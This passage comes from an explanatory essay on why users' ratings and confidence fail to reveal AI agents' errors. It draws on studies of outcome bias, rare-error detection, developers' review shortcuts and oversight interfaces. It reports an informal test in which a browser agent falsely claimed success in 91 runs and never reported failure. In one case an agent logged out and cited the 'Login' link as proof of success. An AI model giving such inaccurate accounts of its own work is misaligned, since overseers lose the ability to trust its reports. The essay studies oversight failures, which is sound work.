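The two assumptions also make a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. Runs are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one addendum will probably misread the next one like it, so 20 similar tasks may amount to only a few independent tests. If only half of the missed mistakes are ever discovered, the likelihood ratio after 20 runs drops from 1.4 to 1.2.

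Users may also want to know how often serious mistakes could be getting through, whoever is to blame. Call this rate $p$. The chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A failure rate of about one run in seven is therefore just compatible with a clean record, though the true rate may be far lower. The 14% bound means only that a higher rate would have produced 20 clean runs less than 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the bound, giving 15% here.) Lowering the bound to 2% would take 149 clean runs with the same agent and the same kind of task.

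### Narrow escapes

A run can end well and still expose a problem with the agent. Suppose an agent with auto-approve on deletes the wrong folder, and the user recovers it only because a colleague happened to copy it the night before. Nothing is lost and the record stays clean, but the deletion shows that the agent can delete folders it should keep. A user who counts this as a good run will draw the wrong conclusion.

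Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people judge near-misses, in which chance helps to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

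In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near-miss made riskier choices than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after a near-miss but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Their riskier choices therefore didn't quite fit the sensible explanation, which is that surviving a danger is some evidence that it was smaller than one thought. A user could similarly agree that an agent still deletes the wrong folder once in 50 runs and yet feel more comfortable leaving it unsupervised.

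How people interpret a near-miss seems to matter. A follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), looked at people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to its abstract, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), they "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards and take more risks. A message telling the user with the deleted folder that the files are safely restored encourages this interpretation. Telling the user that the files survived only because a colleague had a copy would be less reassuring.

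Outcome bias appears even among professional basketball coaches, who make the same kind of decision every few days for high stakes. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin is so narrow that the result is almost uninformative about the team. *The Blame Game*, an article by one of the researchers in Behavioral Scientist, reports that in more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after.

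Coaches also reacted to luck. They have almost no control over how well opponents shoot free throws, but when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the pattern after close games in the NBA and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although in some instances it had weakened over time.

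These data can't show whether coaches change too much after narrow losses or too little after narrow wins. They also don't prove that the coaches misjudged their strategy, because a coach who expects the owner to judge by results has a reason to be seen changing something after a loss. The same may be true of an employee whose agent has just embarrassed the firm.

Baron and Hershey did not test whether outcomes bias people's judgments of their own decisions, which is the kind of judgment users make in a survey. *Outcome bias in self-evaluations* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2022) examined this using Swiss driving tests. Candidates who had narrowly passed the theory exam were less likely than those who had narrowly failed it to pass the practical exam several months later. The paper's explanation is that a narrow pass made candidates think they had prepared well enough, so they prepared less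 well for the next exam. But those who failed presumably had to study again before retaking the theory exam, which may account for some of the difference.

### Learning from an AI's results

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people learn from the results of working with an AI. People learned too slowly in one and often changed the wrong thing in the other.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. The researchers scripted the AI to be right in 30% of grammar trials, 60% of travel trials and 90% of picture trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated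 how likely the AI was to get the next trial right.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In this setting it says that an estimate $m$ should change by

$$\Delta m = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, $t$ is the number of results seen, including this one, and $n_0$ measures how firmly the person held their initial belief. The researchers worked out $n_0$ by asking participants beforehand how one correct or incorrect answer would change their estimate. For someone who starts at 70% with an $n_0$ of 9, a correct first answer should raise the estimate by 3 percentage points, and a wrong one should lower it by 7.

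On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. This is consistent with outcome bias, because people can give one result too much weight when they judge a past decision and still give a series of results too little weight when they estimate how reliable an AI is.

Slow learning protects a user from reading too much into a short run of successes, but it also means that their confidence after several runs still partly reflects what they assumed at the start. In the experiment, each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial estimate about 8 percentage points higher. Two users who have seen identical work may therefore report different confidence because one trusts automation more.

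Impressions also carried over between tasks. If someone finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and some systems are better than others at nearly everything. But the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%, so carryover could mislead them badly. A user who has watched an agent write good emails for a month may trust it too much with the accounts.

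Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every trial, while users of agents often learn only much later how the work turned out, and they may see only one result for many decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a situation closer to that of agent users in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Participants commanded five aircraft in a naval battle game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier, and another suggested how many to send to attack the enemy's. Participants saw a final score only at the end of the game. Each participant played six games, and the researchers analyzed the games of 26 people.

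Neither adviser was ideal, but the advice on defense lowered scores more. Participants scored higher when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, whereas the defensive adviser tended to recommend sending them earlier or in larger groups. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing their defense. After a good game, they mostly kept their timing.

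The sample is small and the games varied in difficulty, so some of the changes may have been reactions to the next game rather than the last score. But a similar pattern could occur with an agent. Suppose the firm learns in March that the December account was wrong. The manager could respond by requiring approval before the agent edits any file, even though this would not prevent the original mistake, which was failing to open a document.

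Later results may not expose the mistake. If the agent still makes a serious error in 2% of runs after the manager changes a setting, there is a 67% chance that the next 20 runs will be clean and the change will appear to have worked.

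## Why errors by AI agents go unnoticed

Many of the mistakes a user misses never come to light, or do so only after someone has asked the user for a rating. The figures for clean records rest on the assumption that these mistakes eventually surface. A user can report only the errors they noticed, so even an honest, unbiased report written minutes after the task can leave out most of what went wrong. The law firm's manager couldn't have misremembered the $23,500, because they never knew about it.

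This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that users give two agents 100 tasks each and complain about every error they notice.

| | Errors | Errors that users notice | Complaints | Errors left in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

B makes half as many errors as A but draws more complaints. A company that chose between them by number of complaints would pick A, and its users would end up with 12 errors in their files instead of none.

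The number of complaints is the number of errors, $E$, multiplied by the detection rate, $d$, which is the share of actual errors that a reviewer finds. A therefore looks better than B whenever

$$E_A d_A < E_B d_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d_A}{d_B} < \frac{E_B}{E_A} = \frac{10}{20}$$

An agent that makes twice as many errors as another still gets fewer complaints if users detect its errors less than half as often. The share of errors that users detect depends on how an agent fails. Users notice a blank cell in a spreadsheet but may well accept a plausible wrong number in the same cell, so an agent that guesses can make more errors than one that leaves cells blank and still get fewer complaints. If users detected the same share of every agent's errors, complaints would understate the errors but still rank the agents correctly.

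The same arithmetic applies to two users of one agent. Suppose the agent makes an error in 20% of tasks, a careful user notices 90% of the errors, a careless user notices 30%, and both give a 5 unless they noticed something wrong:

$$P(5 \mid \text{careful}) = 1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

$$P(5 \mid \text{careless}) = 1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$$

The careful user gives a 5 after 82% of tasks and the careless user after 94%, so a 5 is slight evidence of poor oversight (the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.94, or about 0.87). A lower score is stronger evidence of good oversight, because the careful user gives one after 18% of tasks and the careless user after only 6%.

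Careful users may not lower their rating for an error they corrected. Someone who fixes a wrong total in ten seconds may still be delighted with the other two hours of work. Even if careful users always gave a 5 for that reason, the ratio would rise only to 1/0.94, or about 1.06, and the rating would still be nearly worthless as evidence.

All this depends on how often users miss errors, and there are several reasons to expect them to miss a lot.

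### Rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% of searches did.

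Perhaps people get worse at telling a target from its surroundings when targets are rare, or perhaps they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every item makes some impression on the searcher, and that the impression varies at random but is stronger on average for targets. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impression of a target and that of anything else, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is how strong an impression the searcher requires before reporting a target, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Then

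$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\left(c - \frac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\left(-c - \frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. A false alarm is a report of a target that isn't there.

A person with a sensitivity of 3 and a criterion at the midpoint misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of other items. Moving the criterion up by one standard deviation increases misses to 31% of targets and reduces false alarms to 0.6% of other items. A change in criterion alone could therefore account for misses like those in Wolfe's experiment.

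The evidence favors the explanation that people miss rare targets mainly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter criterion, a difference of 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so some weaker results may have gone unpublished, but the direction of the effect was consistent.

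A stricter criterion makes sense if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If 10 of 1,000 items are targets, the person in the example would make about 67 mistakes with the criterion at the midpoint, nearly all false alarms, and about 9 with the stricter one. But when someone is supervising an agent, a miss is often far worse than a false alarm. Rechecking a correct entry might take the law firm's manager a few minutes, while a missed error goes into the books.

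At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a more reliable agent would still leave fewer errors undetected. Over 1,000 tasks, users would miss 35 errors from an agent that made errors in half of them, and 3 from an agent that made errors in 1%. But the user of the better agent would catch a smaller share of its errors, 70% instead of 93%, and would probably be more satisfied.

The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for users of AI agents. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because being told repeatedly that nothing was there led them to expect nothing. Users of agents seldom get feedback that quickly.

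How common users expect errors to be may also affect how many they notice. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told participants that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses. This led participants to report targets more readily, and they found more of the real ones. An agent's errors may be common, as they were on the accounting benchmark, but a user who overlooks most of them will think they are rare, which could make the user even less likely to recognize the next one.

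Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses in the early experiments were slips of the hand, made because people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly. Participants who had a chance to correct their last answer caught many of these misses. However, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later researchers have mostly found the tendency to miss rare targets hard to eliminate, and it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which, unlike a slip of the hand, an undo button would not fix.

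Extra reviewers help only if each is reasonably good. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems also missed more cases when cases were rare. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced the misses, but not in one experiment where 10% of items were cases, because individuals there already missed more than half of them. If each of five reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 68%.

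Someone searching for a tumor or a weapon knows roughly what it looks like, but to notice the error in the agent's accounts, the law firm's manager would have had to suspect a zero balance.

### Looking less often

Participants in these experiments look at every display, but a user can stop looking, and people tend to monitor a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. It compounds the low-prevalence effect, because a user has to both look at an error and recognize it to catch it. Someone who opens 40% of the files that contain errors, and recognizes 70% of the errors in those files, detects about 28% of the errors overall.

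Mitchell and colleagues list several related problems. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. "Approval fatigue" sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests. Another problem is what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators of a more capable system get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. After a year of automated reconciliations, the law firm's manager might no longer remember how the firm is supposed to record money advanced for a client.

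Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about older automation and generative AI such as chatbots, and some of their evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. The same problems seem likely to affect people who supervise agents, but how large those problems are is uncertain.

It often makes sense to check a reliable agent less, because a user who rereads everything saves little time by delegating. But users judge reliability partly by the errors they notice, and they notice fewer when they check less. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in every 1,000 tasks, and the user recognizes 70% of the errors they look at. A user who checks half of the work notices 35 errors. If they then check only a fifth of the next 1,000 tasks, they notice 14, so the agent seems to have improved even though its error rate is the same.

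### Developers' shortcuts

People who check an agent's work usually look for signs of trouble, and plausible work shows few. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

Professionals judge an agent's work by more elaborate signs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers rarely watched the agent while it ran and concentrated on reviewing the result. This was hard because there was so much code, they had not written it, and they had to reread it after each revision. To cope, they relied on four shortcuts. The last column of the table gives an invented example of what each shortcut could miss.

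| Shortcut | An example from the interviews | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it does | A developer reads the plan and ignores what the agent does "in between" | The agent abandons the plan halfway through |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A developer reviews test results because they are easier to read than code | The code ignores refunds, and no test includes one |
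| Skim the output, explanations and summaries | A developer glances over the names of the methods and the agent's list of changes | A method with a sensible name does the wrong calculation |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | A developer who had only just met the programming language Go ships a feature in it because every line "looked legit" | A mistake that only an experienced Go programmer would recognize |

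*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers put much of their supervision into the plan so that they can supervise less later. They use the plan to expose the agent's assumptions, and some have several agents criticize it. But a good plan helps only if the agent follows it, and one developer in that study called agents "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time" unless someone imposes structure on them. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that an agent's explanation of its actions was wrong about 10% of the time, and that the agent sounded confident whether it was right or wrong.

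Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is a reasonable check on random mistakes, but it is much weaker against mistakes that both agents make, such as a misreading that the prompt's wording makes likely.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair because nobody can read everything a fast agent produces, and tests catch many real faults. Some developers were far stricter when the stakes were high, including one who said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

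The shortcuts are still a problem for anyone relying on self-reports, because each one is a kind of checking. A developer could read the plan, run the tests and look over the changes, then truthfully report a thorough review without having noticed that the code ignores refunds.

The interviews don't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks. To find out what people miss, researchers have to test them on work whose errors the researchers already know.

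### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, came closer to this in three studies at Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, runs code and edits files. Its trace lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

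The researchers first watched people run three tasks at once, as a busy user might. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 | The agent's log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| List every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
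| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find |

These are errors of the person and agent together, and participants noticed some of them. One participant saw that a tuna recipe was missing but thought the other five were "probably good enough". The agent guessed the child's ticket price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

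The pizza case shows how an agent's log can mislead a user who does check it. The participant had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two items, which the participant could have seen in the browser.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarizing it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" design explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For each design, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

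| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

With the flowchart, people failed to identify most of the wrong answers, even though they spent over six minutes on each task and knew they were supposed to judge whether the answer was correct. They did best with the specification but also took longest with it. The comparison between designs is uncertain because each design came with different tasks and the percentages are consistent with only 23 judgments of wrong answers per design. The gap between 39% and 65% would then be six judgments.

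One result supports asking users. Participants' average preferences ranked the three designs in the same order as their accuracy did, with the specification first and the flowchart last. However, two rankings of three designs would match by chance one time in six, and individual preferences varied widely, so this is only weak evidence that people can tell which display helps them.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old trace display and four with the new interface, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

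| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. They made two more correct judgments because they wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, their confidence in their judgment was more than a point higher than before.

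With the old display, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05), so their confidence was some guide to whether the answer was correct. With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way. Users might welcome the new interface as an improvement, but it seems to have made their confidence a less reliable guide.

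The samples are too small to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in participants' confidence when they missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. They said they would not go to that trouble in ordinary use.

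### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

When participants in the design comparison accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another noted that the agent had visited the right website and looked in the directory of people, which seemed logical.

An absurd method is a good reason to reject an answer, and some participants found errors by spotting a missing step. But a sensible method is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 95% of correct runs follow a reasonable-looking process, and so do 85% of incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is then 95/85, or about 1.12, so seeing a reasonable process should barely increase a user's confidence in the answer.

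Agents often make mistakes while carrying out a step that belongs in the plan. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent needs to look up the ticket prices, and a flowchart shows this step as the same box whether the agent found the child's price or made it up. A summary leaves out such details to save the reader time. This may be why participants did worst with the flowchart, although the difference in tasks could also explain it.

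A trace also mostly shows what the agent did, but some errors are things it failed to do. The recipe section that the agent never scrolled to doesn't appear in a list of completed actions, and neither does the law firm's unopened addendum. Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it showed paths the agent had not taken.

They also tended to check what was easiest to check. In the last study, many confirmed that the arithmetic was correct or that a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Such checks can make reviewers feel diligent, but a correct sum doesn't show that the agent added the right prices.

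The researchers suspect that the green check marks in the new interface contributed to the misplaced confidence. They added the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark if the trace recorded it as complete, even when it was not. A product that generated the marks automatically could have the same fault if it relied on the agent's account.

### When agents report success

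An agent's own report can provide no evidence of whether it completed a task. In an informal test, a developer ran a browser agent 160 times, using two models on four simple tasks, such as logging in to a website or deleting items until one was left. After each run, a program checked the web page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent.

The agent falsely reported success in 91 runs and correctly reported it in 64. The other five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. The agent never reported failure, so a user who read only its reports would have seen no failures. Among finished runs, a claim of success was equally likely whether or not the agent had succeeded (a likelihood ratio of 1).

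In separate runs of the login task, an agent using Llama-3.3-70B sometimes logged in, correctly noted that the "Logout" link proved it had succeeded, and then clicked the link. In its final message, it cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence of a successful login. The agent failed silently, in this way or another, in 34 of 89 runs. A hurried user could easily read such a message without noticing that the "Login" link meant the agent was logged out.

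The agent did better when the failure was obvious. When the developer deliberately ended the session partway through the login, the model Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. If agents generally report obvious failures and miss subtle ones, their reports will leave out the failures that users most need to be told about.

This was one person's test of a few models on easy tasks, and the failure rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the task and model. The test shows that an agent's reports can be uninformative, but not how often they are. More capable agents may report on their own work more accurately.

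### Damage in long documents

Errors also build up when a user repeatedly hands the same document to an AI. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music.

Checking thousands of edits by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back together in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers wrote a program for each kind of document to compare the contents, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it. A full test had ten of these round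 trips, or 20 edits.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows the average percentage of content that the three best models preserved. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Tests with a critical failure within 2 edits | Tests with a critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
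| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

The models got through many round trips almost perfectly and then did serious damage in a few, so individual documents did not show the steady decay seen in the averages. Across all models, critical failures accounted for about 80% of the loss.

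With this pattern, a user who checks closely at first and then relaxes can miss the failures. Of the tests in which GPT 5.4 had a critical failure, only a quarter had one in the first two edits. A user who inspected those edits would usually find no critical failure and might reasonably decide to stop checking. Occasional spot checks are little better. If one round trip in ten causes the damage and the user inspects one at random, they have a 10% chance of picking that one, though they could still find the damage later by comparing the document with the original.

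Weaker models' errors mostly deleted content, while the best models' errors mostly altered it. A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong figure, so users may detect a smaller share of better models' errors.

No people reviewed the documents, so the benchmark measures how much they were damaged, not how much of the damage a user would have noticed. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a stress test with little human intervention between steps, and adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialized tools. Giving four of the models basic tools for running code and editing files slightly lowered their scores, but a well-designed product might do better. Python code had less than 1% damage on average. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with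 the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% with the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4.

Some users eventually find an agent's errors, as the fruit-fly researchers did when they reviewed its steps. If someone had asked them to rate the agent before that review, they would have had no error to report.

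## Do users' confidence and effort track the errors they catch?

A user who misses an error can't complain about it, but they might still sense that they didn't look closely enough. If so, asking how confident they are or how carefully they checked could reveal poor oversight that complaints don't. Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most direct test of this by planting errors in a coding agent's work.

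The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totaling members' charges. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand in a task, but the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

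In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent error, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic check. In the remaining two, it failed the check, and a comment explained why. The order of these conditions varied from person to person.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. The researchers also logged prompts, edits, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, and a smartwatch measured their heart activity and breathing. Of the 72 silent-error tasks, 71 had a usable outcome, and participants found and fixed the error in 28 of those (39%).

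### Why a generic check fails

In the task about members' charges, the agent's code ignored refunds because it treated them like canceled charges. These invented tests show what a participant would have seen:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 |
| Approved charge of $40, canceled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

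If a member has approved charges of $A$ and refunds of $R$, the correct total is $A - R$, but the agent's total is $A$. The two differ by $R$, so every test without a refund gives the right answer, however many the user runs. The second test is sensible because the code has to handle cancellations, but it checks a part of the code that works.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-error tasks.

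| Stage reached | Tasks | Why some misses went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic check | 71 | 6 relied on that check alone |
| Made some extra check | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a risk unrelated to the error |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Recognized the error | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
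| Fixed the error | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more errors outside this sequence, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. This brings the totals to 28 successes and 43 misses.

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never checked anything specific to the task. Typical generic checks were rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant ran some test cases as well as the automatic check and explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

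Suppose an employer had asked these participants whether they checked the work beyond the automatic check. They could truthfully have said yes after all 28 successes and 37 of the 43 misses. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.16 (1/0.86) and would raise the chance that the participant had fixed the error from 39% to 43%.

Asking users what they had checked would be more useful than asking about their confidence or effort. Users checked a risk specific to the task in 26 of the 28 successes and 14 of the 43 misses, which is about 2.9 times as often in successes. Knowing that a user had made such a check would raise the estimated chance of a fix from 39% to 65%. However, the researchers identified these checks from logs and recordings, and users might describe their own checks less accurately. Classifying checks also takes judgment, and a second researcher who coded a quarter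 of the data agreed with the first 75% of the time.

### How much a confident rating can show

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error. Average confidence was slightly higher after successes than after misses (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three).

The paper doesn't report how many successes came with a rating of 4 or 5, but the number of misses is enough to set a limit. If $h$ is the share of successes with a high rating, then

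$$P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{high confidence}) = \frac{28h}{28h + 34}$$

Confidence would be most informative if every participant who fixed the error had given a high rating. In that case, 28 of the 62 highly confident participants (45%) would have fixed the error, compared with 39% of all participants. If only 24 of the 28 who fixed it had given a high rating, 41% of highly confident participants would have fixed it.

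In the best case, the likelihood ratio is 43/34, or about 1.26. With only 43 misses, sampling error alone could put the true limit at about 1.5. That would raise the chance of having corrected the error from 39% to 50%, so half of the highly confident participants would still have left it in.

Low confidence might be a better warning, but it would not flag most of the missed errors. Even if every rating of 3 or below came with a missed error, an employer who reviewed only those tasks would have found nine of the misses and overlooked the other 34.

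Confidence was also a poor guide to which errors people tended to miss, as the results for each task show.

| Task | Silent error | Fixed | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
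| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Build a waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

Participants' confidence was highest on the task where most people fixed the error, so the ratings may be somewhat informative. But participants were more confident about the class times, where 11 of 12 left the error in, than about the tags, where half fixed it.

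Participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. But the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI did no better than those who seldom did.

### Confidence and thoroughness are different questions

People usually know more about how carefully they checked code than about whether it is correct. In this experiment, participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence ratings about whether they had caught the silent error. Thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they missed it.

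That gap is a little over half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rating at or above the average for successes would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, raising the chance of a fix from 39% to 53%. This estimate is rough, but it is better than the best case for confidence.

The clearest comparison comes from the 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Ten gave that task the higher rating, four rated both tasks the same and one gave it the lower rating. (The paper's breakdown leaves out one person.)

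Participants also tended to report more thoroughness on tasks where they spent longer or ran the code more often than they usually did. This pattern did not appear in comparisons between people, so someone who usually answered 5 had not necessarily checked more than someone who usually answered 3. An employer could therefore learn something from one employee's rating falling from 5 to 3, but not much from a colleague always answering 3.

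Participants rated their thoroughness after the task, when those who had found an error already knew that their checking had worked. Finding the error may have raised their rating, much as a good outcome makes a decision look better. If so, the ratings partly reflect that success and are less useful for runs without errors, where an employer wants to know whether the user would have noticed one.

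### Time, typing, gaze and heart rate

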